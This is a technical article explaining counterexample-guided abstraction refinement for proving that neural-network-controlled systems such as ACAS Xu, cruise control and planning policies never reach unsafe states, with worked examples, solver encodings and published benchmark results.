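# Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement for verifying neural network policies

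## The safety question and the refinement loop

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) is a method for proving that a system can never enter a bad state. A program builds a simplified model of the system and searches it for a path to a bad state. If it finds a path that the real system cannot follow, it adds detail to the model where the path went wrong and searches again. Computer scientists first used the method on chip designs and software. They have recently adapted it to systems in which a neural network chooses the actions, where testing every situation is impossible and nobody wrote down the rule behind each action.

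### Safety of a closed loop

A policy, or controller, maps the current state of a system, or an observation of it, to an action. Here the policy is a trained neural network. The policy and its environment form a closed-loop system because each action changes the state that the network receives next. If x is the current state, π is the policy and g describes the environment's dynamics, the next state is x' = g(x, π(x)).

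A safety property consists of a set of start states and a set of unsafe states. The system is safe if no run from a start state enters an unsafe state. The property may cover a fixed number of steps (the horizon) or all future time.

Most work on verifying neural networks answers a narrower question. A much-studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, for which engineers compressed a very large table of turn advisories into 45 small networks. A typical property of these networks says that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network commands a turn. This property concerns a single evaluation of a network, so it doesn't establish whether the turn comes early enough or whether the next advisory undoes it. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call the two kinds of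 question step-wise and multi-step, and point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still lead to an accident because small errors add up.

A single bad test run refutes safety, but good runs cannot prove it, because a system with continuous positions and speeds always has untried states. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) found the closed loop unsafe even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They then tested how often random simulation would expose the problem, running a hundred batches of 1.5 million simulations for each of two cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 near-collisions on average. With the aircraft also closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the hundred batches found none. In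 the few failures found in the vertical case, the system's own aircraft was always flying at 343 feet per second or slower, whereas Bak and Tran's own search found a failure at 964 feet per second.

### What a simplified model can prove

An abstraction is a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly more. The usual construction groups the concrete states into finitely many abstract states, or cells, and draws a transition from cell A to cell B whenever at least one state in A has its successor in B. A cell is a start cell if it contains any start state, and unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. Extra transitions are allowed, but a missing one invalidates the abstraction because the model may then leave out a real behaviour. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) lists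 missing transitions among the typical errors of inexperienced model-builders.

The reason a safe abstraction implies a safe system takes two lines:

- Suppose a real run x₀, x₁, …, xₙ leads from a start state to an unsafe state. Then the cells of x₀, x₁, …, xₙ form an abstract path from a start cell to an unsafe cell.
- So if the abstraction has no such path, the real system has no such run.

An abstract path to an unsafe state does not prove that the real system can reach one. An abstract path A → B → C requires some state in A that steps into B and some state in B that steps into C, but these steps may belong to different runs. For example, an abstraction of a traffic light might merge green and yellow into one state, "go". Because green steps to yellow, "go" has a transition to itself, so the abstract light can stay on "go" forever, although the real light always returns to red. An abstract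 path like this, which no real run follows, is called a spurious counterexample.

### The loop

Using counterexamples to guide the abstraction goes back to Robert Kurshan's localization reduction of 1994, which began with the few components of a design closest to the property and added others when a counterexample proved spurious. In Kurshan's method, each variable was either fully in the model or fully out. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, made the refinement steps finer and gave the method its name. The journal version, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003), gives the full account.

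1. Abstract. Build a first, coarse set of cells. Clarke and colleagues take them from the text of the design: two states share a cell if no condition in the program or in the property tells them apart. In one of their examples, two variables with three values each have nine joint values, and the conditions x = y, x < y and y = 2 sort these into five cells.
2. Check. Search the abstraction for a path from a start cell to an unsafe cell. If there is none, the real system is safe and the loop ends.
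3. Test the counterexample. Take the real start states in the first cell of the path, compute all their successors, keep those that lie in the second cell, and continue along the path. If some state survives to the last cell, a real run exists. If the set becomes empty on the way, the counterexample is spurious.
4. Refine. Split the cell where the set died out, so that this path disappears, and go back to step 2.

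A twelve-state example from both papers shows the last two steps. The states 1 to 12 lie in four cells of three, and the abstract path runs through all four. The surviving sets are {1, 2, 3}, then {4, 5, 6}, then {9}, then nothing. State 9 is a dead end because real runs reach it but it has no transition into the last cell. State 7, in the same cell, has such a transition, but no run reaches it. The false path exists only because 7 and 9 share a cell, so any split that separates them removes it. State 8 is neither reachable nor connected to the last cell, so it can go on either side. Clarke and colleagues prove that this freedom makes finding the split with the fewest new cells NP-hard, so they use a fast rule that always removes the false path but may create more cells than necessary.

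Their main example was a multimedia processor from Fujitsu with about 500 registers. Two leading model checkers of the day, programs that search a finite model exhaustively, could not handle it. The new loop needed three refinements and exposed a previously unknown bug.

The loop can end with a proof of safety, a real violation, or an exhausted budget of time, memory or permitted splits. On a finite model, a large enough budget would always settle the question, because splitting has to stop at single states, but with continuous states even unlimited time may not be enough. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) ran a version of the loop on 27 trained policies for small planning problems such as stacking blocks and sliding tiles, with a limit of twelve hours for each. Their main variant proved 14 policies safe, found real violations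 in 6 and ran out of time on 7.

Bak and Tran's ACAS Xu analysis used a closely related method and ended with a real counterexample. They rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before passing it to the network, searched backwards from collisions, and replayed each counterexample on the original networks. If the replay was harmless, they planned to halve the grid spacing. On the coarsest grid, the search took less than a minute to find a collision that the replay confirmed. If they had found none, the proof would have covered only the rounded system, because rounding changes the system's behaviour. A true abstraction keeps all the original behaviours and may add others, so a proof about it also covers the original system.

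### One neuron, three grids

The whole loop fits on a system with one number as its state and one neuron as its policy. Let

x' = x + u, with u = −ReLU(x),

where ReLU(x) is x for positive x and 0 otherwise. The start states are 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the unsafe states are x ≤ −0.3.

It is easy to check by hand that the system is safe for all time. For x ≥ 0, the action is u = −x, so x' = 0 and the state stays at 0 after one step. For x < 0, the action is 0 and the state does not move.

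Now let a program look for the proof with cells and simple bounds. It uses half-open cells of width w, that is [kw, (k+1)w) for whole numbers k. For each cell it bounds x, bounds the network's output u separately, and adds the two ranges. In a cell with k ≥ 0,

x lies in [kw, (k+1)w) and u lies in (−(k+1)w, −kw], so x + u lies in (−w, w).

The k cancels, so every start cell has the same two abstract successors, [0, w) and [−w, 0). The first is itself a start cell. In the second, the action is exactly 0, so the cell's only successor is itself. The abstraction therefore reaches only one cell below zero, and the verdict depends on whether that cell contains an unsafe state.

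| Width w | Cell reached below zero | Contains a state at or below −0.3? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, 0) | yes | spurious counterexample |
| 0.5 | [−0.5, 0) | yes | spurious counterexample |
| 0.25 | [−0.25, 0) | no | proof of safety |

At width 1, the abstract counterexample is a single step from [0, 1) to [−1, 0). The real start states in the first cell are all of [0, 1), and their only true successor is 0, which is not in [−1, 0). The counterexample is therefore spurious, and the program halves the cells. Width 0.5 fails in the same way. At width 0.25, the bounds still allow a start state to land anywhere in (−0.25, 0), but a state there stays where it is, and none of those states is unsafe. The proof holds for an unbounded horizon even though the abstraction still allows start states to go below zero, which they never do under the true dynamics.

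The false alarms here come from a transition that appears only because x and u are bounded separately, which loses the fact that u = −x. Clarke and colleagues call such transitions virtual. No state in [0, 1) steps below zero, so there is no state to separate from the rest, as there was with state 7 in the twelve-state example. A program that kept the relation between x and u would have finished at width 1. In general, the more crudely the method computes transitions, the smaller its cells have to be.

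It also matters which cells the program splits. Splitting only the target cell [−1, 0) at −0.3 does not help, because the start cell of width 1 still maps into (−1, 1), which overlaps the unsafe piece. Splitting only the start cells fails too, because their smaller images still touch the undivided target. The half-open edges matter too. If neighbouring cells shared end points, a cell whose states do not move would appear to have a transition into the cell below it, that cell into the next, and so on down to −0.3, however narrow the cells were.

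### Where a neural policy changes the loop

The four steps are not specific to neural networks, and in principle one can encode the network as constraints and use a standard tool. Vinzent and colleagues tried this with nuXmv, an established model checker, on the same 27 policies. It found all six violations, three of them much faster than their own main variant, but proved no policy safe. Their adapted loop differs from the four steps in three places.

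The first is computing transitions. To decide whether cell A has a transition to cell B, the program must check whether any state in A makes the network choose an action that leads into B. This took one line of arithmetic with a single neuron, but with hundreds it is a hard search problem, and the program has to solve one for each candidate transition.

Testing a counterexample must now account for a new way that a path can fail. Even if the environment permits every step, a real run may reach a state s in the right cell where the network chooses a different action from the one the path requires. The abstraction contains the transition because the network chooses the required action at another state in the same cell.

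Refinement also requires choosing where to cut, and a trained network lacks the explicit conditions, such as x < y, that suggest this in a chip design or a program. The natural place to cut is the network's decision boundary, where its output switches from one action to another, but Vinzent and colleagues leave a precise description of that boundary to future work and cut with simple bounds on single variables. In the one-neuron system, the corresponding boundary is x = 0, where the neuron switches on, and the grid had a cell edge there. Shifting the grid by half a cell brings back the false alarm at width 0.25, because the cell [−0.375, −0.125) is then reachable and contains unsafe states.

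## Dividing a continuous state space into cells

A policy that reads positions and speeds has infinitely many possible inputs, but the search for a path to an unsafe state needs a finite graph. To build this graph, a program first divides the state space into cells. For each cell, it bounds the actions that the network can choose and the next states that the environment can produce under those actions. It then draws an edge from the cell to every cell that contains a next state within those bounds. The set of all true next states of a cell is its image.

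### From a cell to its edges

The simplest partition is a grid of boxes. Take a cart with position p and speed v, whose network chooses a push u:

p' = p + v, v' = v + u.

Dividing the plane into unit squares gives, for example, the cell with p in [2, 3) and v in [0, 1). If the network's outputs on this cell range from −0.4 to −0.1, then p' lies in [2, 4) and v' lies in [−0.4, 0.9). Each range touches two grid intervals, so the cell gets four edges. But if the program can only establish that u lies between −1.2 and 0.3, the range for v' grows to [−1.2, 1.3), which touches four intervals, and the cell gets eight edges. The four extra edges come from the loose bound on the network. Evaluating the network at the corners of the cell would be quicker but unsound, because the network's output can peak in the interior.

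The bound on the dynamics is another source of overapproximation. One of the test systems of Peper and colleagues has no neural network. Each step rotates the plane and shrinks it towards a fixed point, so the image of a unit square is a tilted square with area 0.73. The smallest upright box around it measures 1.1 by 1.1, an area of 1.21. The box is convenient because a program can compare it with grid cells one coordinate at a time, but its corners may touch cells that the tilted square misses. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, boxes produced an average of 4.07 successors per cell, while polytopes, flat-sided shapes that can follow the tilt, produced 3.64.

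Peper and colleagues also tried sampling, which runs the system from random states and adds edges only for the transitions observed. This gave 3.27 successors per cell. A polytope represents the image of a linear map exactly, so many of the edges missing from the sampled graph are probably real. Sampling guarantees with 99% confidence that a uniformly random state has less than a 1% chance of taking a transition missing from the graph. In a space of 10,000 equal cells, this guarantee would still hold if the graph lacked every edge out of 99 cells, so a safety proof on such a graph does not rule out every violation.

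Smaller cells reduce both kinds of excess, because the network's output varies less over a small cell and the dynamics distort the cell less. Some designers avoid the need to bound the network's output by using controllers that assign a single action to each cell, as in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026).

### Keeping the state and the action together

Exact bounds on the network and exact arithmetic for the dynamics can still give a poor result if the program computes them separately. This caused the false alarms in the one-neuron system, where x' = x + u and u = −ReLU(x). Separate ranges for x and u allow pairs that never occur, such as x = 0.1 with u = −0.9.

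The remedy is to bound the whole step as one function of x. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a tool that does this. It treats the policy and the dynamics as a single chain of elementary operations and encloses the result between two linear functions of the state. On [0, 1) the neuron is always on, so ReLU(x) = x and

x' = x − x = 0.

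The start cell's only successor is therefore itself, and the proof succeeds at width 1 without any splitting.

A cell that straddles the switching point is harder because the neuron is on in one part and off in the other. Let the cell run from −a to b, with a and b positive. On this cell, ReLU(x) is at least x and at most b(x + a)/(a + b), the straight line that joins its two end values. Substituting these bounds gives

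a(x − b)/(a + b) ≤ x' ≤ 0,

and the left side is smallest at x = −a, where it equals −a. The computed range [−a, 0] is again the exact image, whereas separate bounds would give [−a − b, b]. The linked bounds also remove the false alarm that came from shifting the grid of width 0.25 by half a cell. The cell [−0.125, 0.125) now maps into itself, and no run of the abstraction leaves the start cells.

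In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) encoded the state, the network and the next state in a single optimisation problem, and proved safety for most of the trained policies they tested when the sensors were exact. They also tried analysing the network alone to find the range of observations in which each action is possible, then using those ranges as rules for the environment. This second method failed on every instance, because it either reported a possible violation that it could not confirm or rule out, or ran out of time.

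Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, keep the same link for a whole family of policies. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so around almost every state it has the form u = Kx + b. They divide the possible values of K and b into cells as well, and compute the image of each state cell under each parameter cell. The resulting graph covers every ReLU policy whose K and b lie in the chosen range, but building it requires dividing many more dimensions. With n state variables and one action, K and b add n + 1 dimensions to the original n.

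### Choosing where to cut

Engineers had to refine abstractions of continuous state spaces long before they used neural controllers. A hybrid system combines continuous quantities, such as a temperature, with discrete modes, such as heating and cooling. In 2003 two groups published independently developed versions of CEGAR for such systems.

Alur, Dang and Ivančić, in *Counter-Example Guided Predicate Abstraction of Hybrid Systems*, define cells by linear predicates, each of which cuts the space along a plane. With k predicates, each mode has up to 2^k cells. When a counterexample proves spurious, their program looks for planes that separate the states that real runs reach just before the failing step from the states where that step is possible. If each of these two sets consists of K convex pieces, the method may need as many as 2^(K+1) − 1 planes, although far fewer usually suffice. Each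 new plane also cuts every other cell it crosses, including cells unrelated to the spurious counterexample.

In the thermostat example from Alur and colleagues, automatic cuts produced a much larger abstraction than a predicate chosen by hand. The model's own conditions supply nine predicates. If a person adds a tenth, which compares the clock with zero, the proof succeeds with 35 reachable abstract states. For illustration, Alur and colleagues left that predicate out and switched off a quicker check. The program then needed three rounds of refinement and 19 new planes, and the final abstraction had 358 reachable states.

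Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues, in *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*, split only the cells on the false path, separating the states that real runs reach along the path from the rest. If no reached state can take the next step, they delete the edge for that step. This would settle the one-neuron example at width 1, because the exact image of [0, 1) misses [−1, 0). But programs can rarely compute exact images of continuous dynamics, and an over-approximation may fail to expose a false path. With separate bounds, for example, the check would return (−1, 1) again and keep the false edge. Even approximate images take a lot of computation, so Fehnker, Clarke and colleagues, in *Refining Abstractions of Hybrid Systems Using Counterexample Fragments*, work with parts of a counterexample, which are often enough to rule it out.

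Tools for neural policies often keep their cells box-shaped because programs that bound a network's outputs naturally take boxes as input. The most direct refinement halves every side of a box. This needs no analysis, but in n dimensions it replaces one cell with 2^n, which is 16 cells in four dimensions and 4,096 in twelve.

Halving a single side produces only two cells, but the program must choose the side well. One rule is to make the cut that most reduces the width of the image. Suppose the network's output changes by 20 for each unit of angle and by 1 for each unit of position, and a cell is 0.1 wide in angle and 1 wide in position. The angle then contributes about 2 to the output's range and the position about 1, so the program should cut the angle even though that side is already ten times shorter. To apply this rule, the program must estimate these slopes for every cell. It can also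 split cells unnecessarily when their images are wide but far from any unsafe state. Li and colleagues' tool limits this waste by splitting only boxes whose bounds are inconclusive, and it can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

A cut along the policy's decision boundary leaves a single action on each side, so it removes the mixture of actions that causes many false edges. Bacci and colleagues achieve this without constructing the boundary. For each action, they compute a separate image under the constraint that the network scores that action highest. The constraint requires an on-or-off variable for every hidden neuron. Most of their networks had 128 hidden neurons, which allows 2^128 combinations in principle, although the solver can rule out most of them without trying each one. The resulting pieces are also no longer boxes, so they are harder to store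 and to test for overlap.

### Growth with dimension

Dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives 10^4 cells for a system with four state variables and 10^12 for one with twelve, a common number in drone models. The number of edges grows even faster. If a cell's image is the size of one cell, it usually crosses a grid line in every dimension, so in n dimensions it touches 2^n cells. In twelve dimensions, each of the 10^12 cells would then have 4,096 successors.

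Peper and colleagues' largest grid, for a simple vehicle steering around an obstacle, divided each of three dimensions into 60 intervals, giving 216,000 cells. It took 9 seconds to build with boxes and 162 seconds with polytopes. At the speed of the box method, 10^12 cells would take more than a year, even if the time per cell did not rise with the dimension.

The refinement loop is meant to limit the number of cells by adding detail only where a counterexample shows it is needed. A program can also build cells only when the abstraction reaches them. The thermostat's 28 predicates allow up to 268 million combinations in each mode, but the search reached only 358 abstract states in total. The reduction depends on how much of the space the policy visits from its start states and how closely runs approach the unsafe set.

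Peper and colleagues' own trial of CEGAR showed no such saving. They used mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, with a trained neural network choosing the throttle. Among the start cells from which the car does reach the top, they measured the share for which the abstraction gave a proof. A uniform 100 by 100 grid took 0.18 seconds to build and gave proofs for 84% of these cells. CEGAR began with a 20 by 20 grid, which gave proofs for 8%. After 77 minutes of refinement, the abstraction had about 6,500 cells and gave proofs for 43%.

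Two features of this trial worked against refinement. Every cell counted as a start cell, so the program could not ignore any region. The property also required the car to reach the top eventually, and an edge from a cell to itself is enough to make the proof fail, because the abstract car can stay in that cell forever. About two thirds of the cells in the coarse grid had such an edge. These loops are harmless for a safety property, since a car that stays in a safe cell is safe. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how CEGAR performs on safety from a small start set, but it does show that a fine uniform grid can be hard to improve on in two dimensions. On the steering problem, refinement increased the number of cells from 8,000 to about 15,000 and brought no gain.

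A partition can also follow the system's dynamics instead of a grid. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, train a small ReLU network to approximate the environment's dynamics and then prove a bound on its error. Each pattern of active and inactive neurons corresponds to one region with simple linear dynamics, so training determines where the regions lie. They note that tools for hybrid systems rarely handle more than about a hundred discrete states, so the number of regions matters. According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), the leading algorithms either find small abstractions slowly or produce large ones quickly.

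### Why refinement may never finish

With continuous states, whether the splitting ends depends on the safety margin, which is the distance between the states the system visits and the unsafe ones. If the unsafe set in the one-neuron example becomes x < −m, the margin is m. With separate bounds, the abstraction reaches the cell [−w, 0) for every width w, but this cell contains no unsafe state once w is at most m.

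If m = 0, the real system is still safe, since no run from a start state goes below 0. But [−w, 0) consists entirely of unsafe states, however small w is, so the program keeps finding false alarms, detecting that they are false and halving the cells forever. The linked bounds show that the start cell maps to 0, which proves safety at width 1.

A small positive margin lets the loop finish but can require a great deal of computation. If cells start at width 1, a margin of 0.3 takes two rounds of halving and a margin of 0.001 takes ten. In four dimensions, ten rounds of halving every side split one cell into 2^40, or about 10^12, smaller cells.

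For a fixed number of steps, a positive margin is enough in principle if the closed-loop system is continuous, its states stay in a bounded region, and the computed images become exact as the cells shrink. Over unlimited time it may not be enough. For example, suppose a system rotates the plane by one radian at every step, starting inside a circle of radius 1, and the unsafe states lie beyond radius 2. The system is safe, with a margin of 1. If the cells are boxes or other polygons, an abstraction that proves this for all time needs a finite collection of them that contains the start states, avoids the unsafe ones and maps into itself.

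- Turning preserves area, so a collection that maps into itself must map exactly onto itself.
- Its farthest corner from the centre must therefore land on another corner at every step.
- One radian is not a rational fraction of a full turn, so that corner never returns to an earlier position, and the collection would need infinitely many corners.

No finite polygonal partition can prove this system safe, but a single round cell of radius 1 can. The shape of the cells can therefore matter more than their size. Clarke and colleagues say their hybrid procedure is not guaranteed to terminate, in part because there may be no finite abstraction that settles whether a system is safe.

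No algorithm can remove the problem in general. A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that closed-loop safety is undecidable for non-linear environments, whatever the controller. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) shows that a ReLU network alone is enough to make the question undecidable. This holds with a trivial environment, whole-number weights and a single start state, even for networks with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, or with one hidden layer of unrestricted width. Such proofs typically make the system imitate a computer program, so deciding whether it reaches a given state would mean deciding whether the program halts.

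CEGAR has guarantees for some restricted classes of systems, even though the general problem is undecidable. In *Hybrid Automata-based CEGAR for Rectangular Hybrid Systems*, Prabhakar, Duggirala and colleagues (2013) study systems in which each variable changes at a rate within fixed limits. They prove their version of CEGAR complete if a variable is also reset whenever its limits change. A system controlled by a trained network rarely has such a simple form.

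### Proofs for unlimited time

Bacci and colleagues extended this work to neural controllers that run indefinitely, and describe their method as the first to verify such systems without a time limit. They start with the set of start states and over-approximate the states reachable in one step, then in two, and so on, without using a fixed grid. If a new set lies inside the union of the earlier ones, no later step can add new states. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state either, the policy is safe for all time. The procedure may never reach a step where both conditions hold.

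Each set of states is a union of polyhedra whose faces point in directions from a template chosen in advance. For each direction, the program finds how far the next states can extend by solving an optimisation problem that contains both the dynamics and the network. If the dynamics are non-linear, it divides the relevant variables into intervals and keeps splitting them until each interval's range of outputs is small enough.

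A cruise-control problem shows why it matters in which directions a template bounds the states. One car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and the policy chooses at each step whether to accelerate or brake. Boxes bound each car's position separately, so they lose the gap between the cars, and the analysis reports a crash that cannot happen. Octagons also bound the sums and differences of pairs of variables, so they keep the gap. But they still bound the distance each car has travelled, which keeps growing, so every new set contains new states and the procedure does not stop. The template that worked bounds the gap and the difference in speed, but not the absolute positions.

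Bacci and colleagues allowed 300 seconds for each policy. In the bouncing-ball problem, the policy must keep a ball bouncing by hitting it downwards. In cart-pole, it must keep a pole upright on a moving cart.

| Problem | Template | Policies proved safe | Average time for a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | boxes | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | octagons | 11 of 11 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | chosen by hand | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
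| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | chosen by hand | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, time step 0.001 | chosen by hand | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, time step 0.02 | chosen by hand | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

Bacci and colleagues' procedure never proves a policy unsafe. When its over-approximation includes an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, so the other 17 cruise-control policies may be unsafe, or safe but unproved. The fall in the cruise-control results therefore does not fully support their conclusion that only a small fraction of the policies remain safe under sensor error.

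The method also lacks CEGAR's refinement step. If a template fails, a person has to find a better one, as happened with both cruise control and cart-pole. Giacobbe co-wrote a counterexample-guided method for refining template polyhedra in 2017, but Bacci and colleagues leave automated refinement for neural controllers to future work.

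## Computing transitions when a network chooses the action

If a policy picks from a short list of actions, such as left and right, a program can find the edges between cells without bounding the network's output. It can use a solver to check whether the policy ever takes a step from one cell to another. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann presented a method based on this check, which they called policy predicate abstraction, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022).

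The method requires discrete actions and a state made up of bounded integers. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann extended it to random outcomes in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2026) and listed continuous state variables as future work. A more recent application, by Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (2026), also uses bounded integers. Such systems have finitely many states, but often too many to list. One of the 2022 test problems, in which a truck carries packages across a bridge, has more than 11.7 million start states.

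### The question behind each edge

Predicates such as x ≥ 3 or x ≥ y again define the cells. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) represents a cell as a string of k bits, one for each predicate. Some strings describe no state, such as any string in which x ≥ 5 is true and x ≥ 3 is false.

The environment's rules are operators, each with an action label, a guard that determines when it applies, and an update that gives the next state. Several operators can share a label. In a sliding-tile puzzle, for example, "left" has two operators for each tile that might move, one for when the move succeeds and one for when it fails. The policy chooses only the label, and any operator with that label whose guard holds may run.

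For a source cell A, a target cell B and an operator, the abstract transition problem asks whether there is a state s such that

- s lies in A,
- the guard holds at s,
- the update turns s into a state in B, and
- the network picks the operator's action at s.

A single state has to meet all four conditions, so the query keeps the state and the action linked. Ordinary predicate abstraction uses only the first three, so its graph covers everything any policy could do.

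Vinzent and colleagues illustrate the first three conditions with two variables, x and y, that range from 0 to 5, and the single predicate x ≥ y. An operator lowers x by 1 whenever x ≥ y. To find out whether it leads from the cell where x ≥ y to the cell where x < y, the solver looks for whole numbers with

x ≥ y, x' = x − 1, x' ≤ y − 1,

where all values stay between 0 and 5. These constraints force x = y, and x = y = 1 is a solution. Ordinary predicate abstraction therefore draws the edge.

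### Writing the network as constraints

Now let a small network choose between lowering x and waiting. It has one hidden neuron, h, and gives each action a score:

h = ReLU(2x − 5), score(lower) = x − h, score(wait) = 2.2.

To include this policy in the query, the program adds

- z = 2x − 5,
- if z ≥ 0 then h = z, otherwise h = 0, and
- x − h > 2.2.

The first two lines encode the neuron, and a larger network needs two such lines for every hidden neuron. The last line encodes the choice of action. With more actions, the encoding needs one inequality comparing the chosen action with each other action.

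For x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the score for lowering x is 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0. It never exceeds 2.2, so this policy always waits, and its abstraction no longer contains the edge.

The strict inequality carries a small risk of omitting a real transition from the abstraction. If two actions tie for the highest score at some state, the encoding excludes both, although the real policy would still choose one. Using ≥ instead would avoid this but would add some extra transitions.

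A solution to such a query only adds a transition to the abstraction, whereas in the single-decision checks that Marzari and colleagues describe, a solution is itself a violation.

### Why a query can be hard

The difficulty comes from the if-then-else in every neuron. If it were fixed which neurons were on, the network would reduce to a linear formula. But the largest networks in the 2022 experiments had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, which allows 2^128 on-or-off combinations. Most of Bacci and colleagues' networks allow the same number.

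In general the query is NP-complete. A program can check a "yes" answer quickly if it is given a suitable hint, and a fast method for this query would give a fast method for every other problem whose "yes" answers can be checked this way. For whole-number states, the hint is the state itself, because the program can run the network on it.

The other half of the proof translates a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a query. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Let a, b and c be state variables with values 0 and 1. The clause becomes

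1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. With m clauses, let the sum of these expressions be the score of one action, and give the only other action the constant score m − ½. The network picks the first action at some state exactly when all the clauses can hold together.

The clause neuron in this construction comes from *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), which studies networks with real-valued inputs. Because an input such as a could then also be 0.5, the proof has to force the inputs to behave like true and false. A real number may also need too many digits to serve as a hint, so Sälzer and Lange use the list of neurons that are on instead. A linear program can recover a suitable input from that list. Their proof closes gaps in a well-known 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues. They also show that the problem stays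 NP-complete with one hidden layer and a single output, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit.

Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem. But NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many queries are easy because the bounds of the cell already determine whether most neurons are on. Integer variables can also make queries hard, since deciding whether linear constraints over integers have a solution is NP-complete even without a network.

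### Trying cheaper checks first

The program avoids most of the expensive work by asking easier questions first.

1. It leaves out the network. If no state meets the first three conditions, there is no edge.
2. It adds the network but lets the variables take any real value. Marabou, a solver built for ReLU networks with linear constraints on their inputs and outputs, can answer this relaxed query. If there is no real solution, there is no whole-number solution either.
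3. If Marabou finds a solution in whole numbers, the edge exists. If some variable has a fractional value, the program splits the query at that value and calls Marabou on both parts. This is known as branch and bound.

In the small example, Marabou could return x = y = 2.5, where lowering x scores 2.5 and beats waiting. The program then tries x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3 separately. When x ≤ 2, the neuron is off and the score is x, which is at most 2. When x ≥ 3, the neuron is on and the score is 5 − x, which is also at most 2. Neither case has a solution, so there is no edge.

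A program could also stop after the relaxed query and draw an edge whenever a real solution exists. This is sound, but it would add a false edge in the example.

Vinzent and colleagues compared these options in 2022, with limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory per run. When they sent all queries that contained the network to Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, the program finished in only a few settings. Calling Marabou first and Z3 afterwards helped but was still slow. Branch and bound, which never gives Z3 a query that contains the network, was the fastest exact method and took only slightly longer than the relaxed queries alone.

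They also tested a preliminary query that checks whether the network picks a given action anywhere in the source cell. A negative answer rules out all edges for that action at once. This sometimes saved time with small cells, but the extra query usually took more time than it saved with large ones.

If the states were continuous and the guards, updates and predicates were linear, Marabou's relaxed query would be exact, so the program could skip branch and bound. But with continuous states, refinement might never end.

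### One copy of the network or one per step

Bounded model checking uses a solver to search for an entire unsafe run of length L. The query needs a copy of the network for each step, so ten steps with a 128-neuron policy involve 1,280 if-then-else constraints. Any solution is a real violation. If none exists, the program has ruled out unsafe runs of length L only, and must try the next length.

Each query in policy predicate abstraction contains one copy of the network, even when the proof covers unlimited time. But the verifier has to solve many such queries and handle spurious counterexamples.

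Vinzent and colleagues measured how many steps bounded model checking could cover within the resource limits for policies in Racetrack, Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle. In Racetrack, a car must avoid walls. In Blocksworld, the policy must stack blocks without putting too many on the table, and in the 8-puzzle, it must slide tiles while avoiding an unsafe position. In the last two problems, a failed move raises a cost counter, which only some of the policies take as input.

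| Problem | 16 neurons per layer | 32 per layer | 64 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 12 steps | 11 | 7 |
| 6 blocks, policy reads costs | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 blocks, policy ignores costs | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 8-puzzle, policy ignores costs | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 8-puzzle, policy reads costs | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Truck and bridge | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Bounded model checking did find short violations. On Racetrack, it found a three-step crash with the smallest network in 37 seconds. On the truck problem, finding a one-step violation took 57 seconds with the smallest network and 20,548 seconds with the next size up. The comparison probably understates what bounded model checking can do, because it used Z3, which had also failed on most of the abstraction queries.

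The simplest alternative, listing every reachable state, settled each Racetrack policy in less than a second but ran out of memory on everything else.

### Coarse and fine predicates

The 2022 program needed its predicates as input, although a later version finds them automatically. Vinzent and colleagues started with a few predicates of the form "variable v is at least c" and added more until every state had its own cell. This let them measure how running time depends on cell size.

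Queries over large cells take more computation because the network's inputs can vary widely. In the small example, a cell that allows x to range from 0 to 5 lets 2x − 5 range from −5 to 5, so the solver has to consider the neuron both on and off. If the cell instead limits x to at most 2, the neuron is always off. Smaller cells reduce the computation per query but require more queries. They can also remove false edges, so that the search reaches fewer cells.

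In Blocksworld, the best balance came at 40% of the full predicate set in one experiment and 56% in another. These predicates captured everything except the cost counters, and the program proved every start cell safe. In the 8-puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 start cells safe, many of them before it had the full predicate set.

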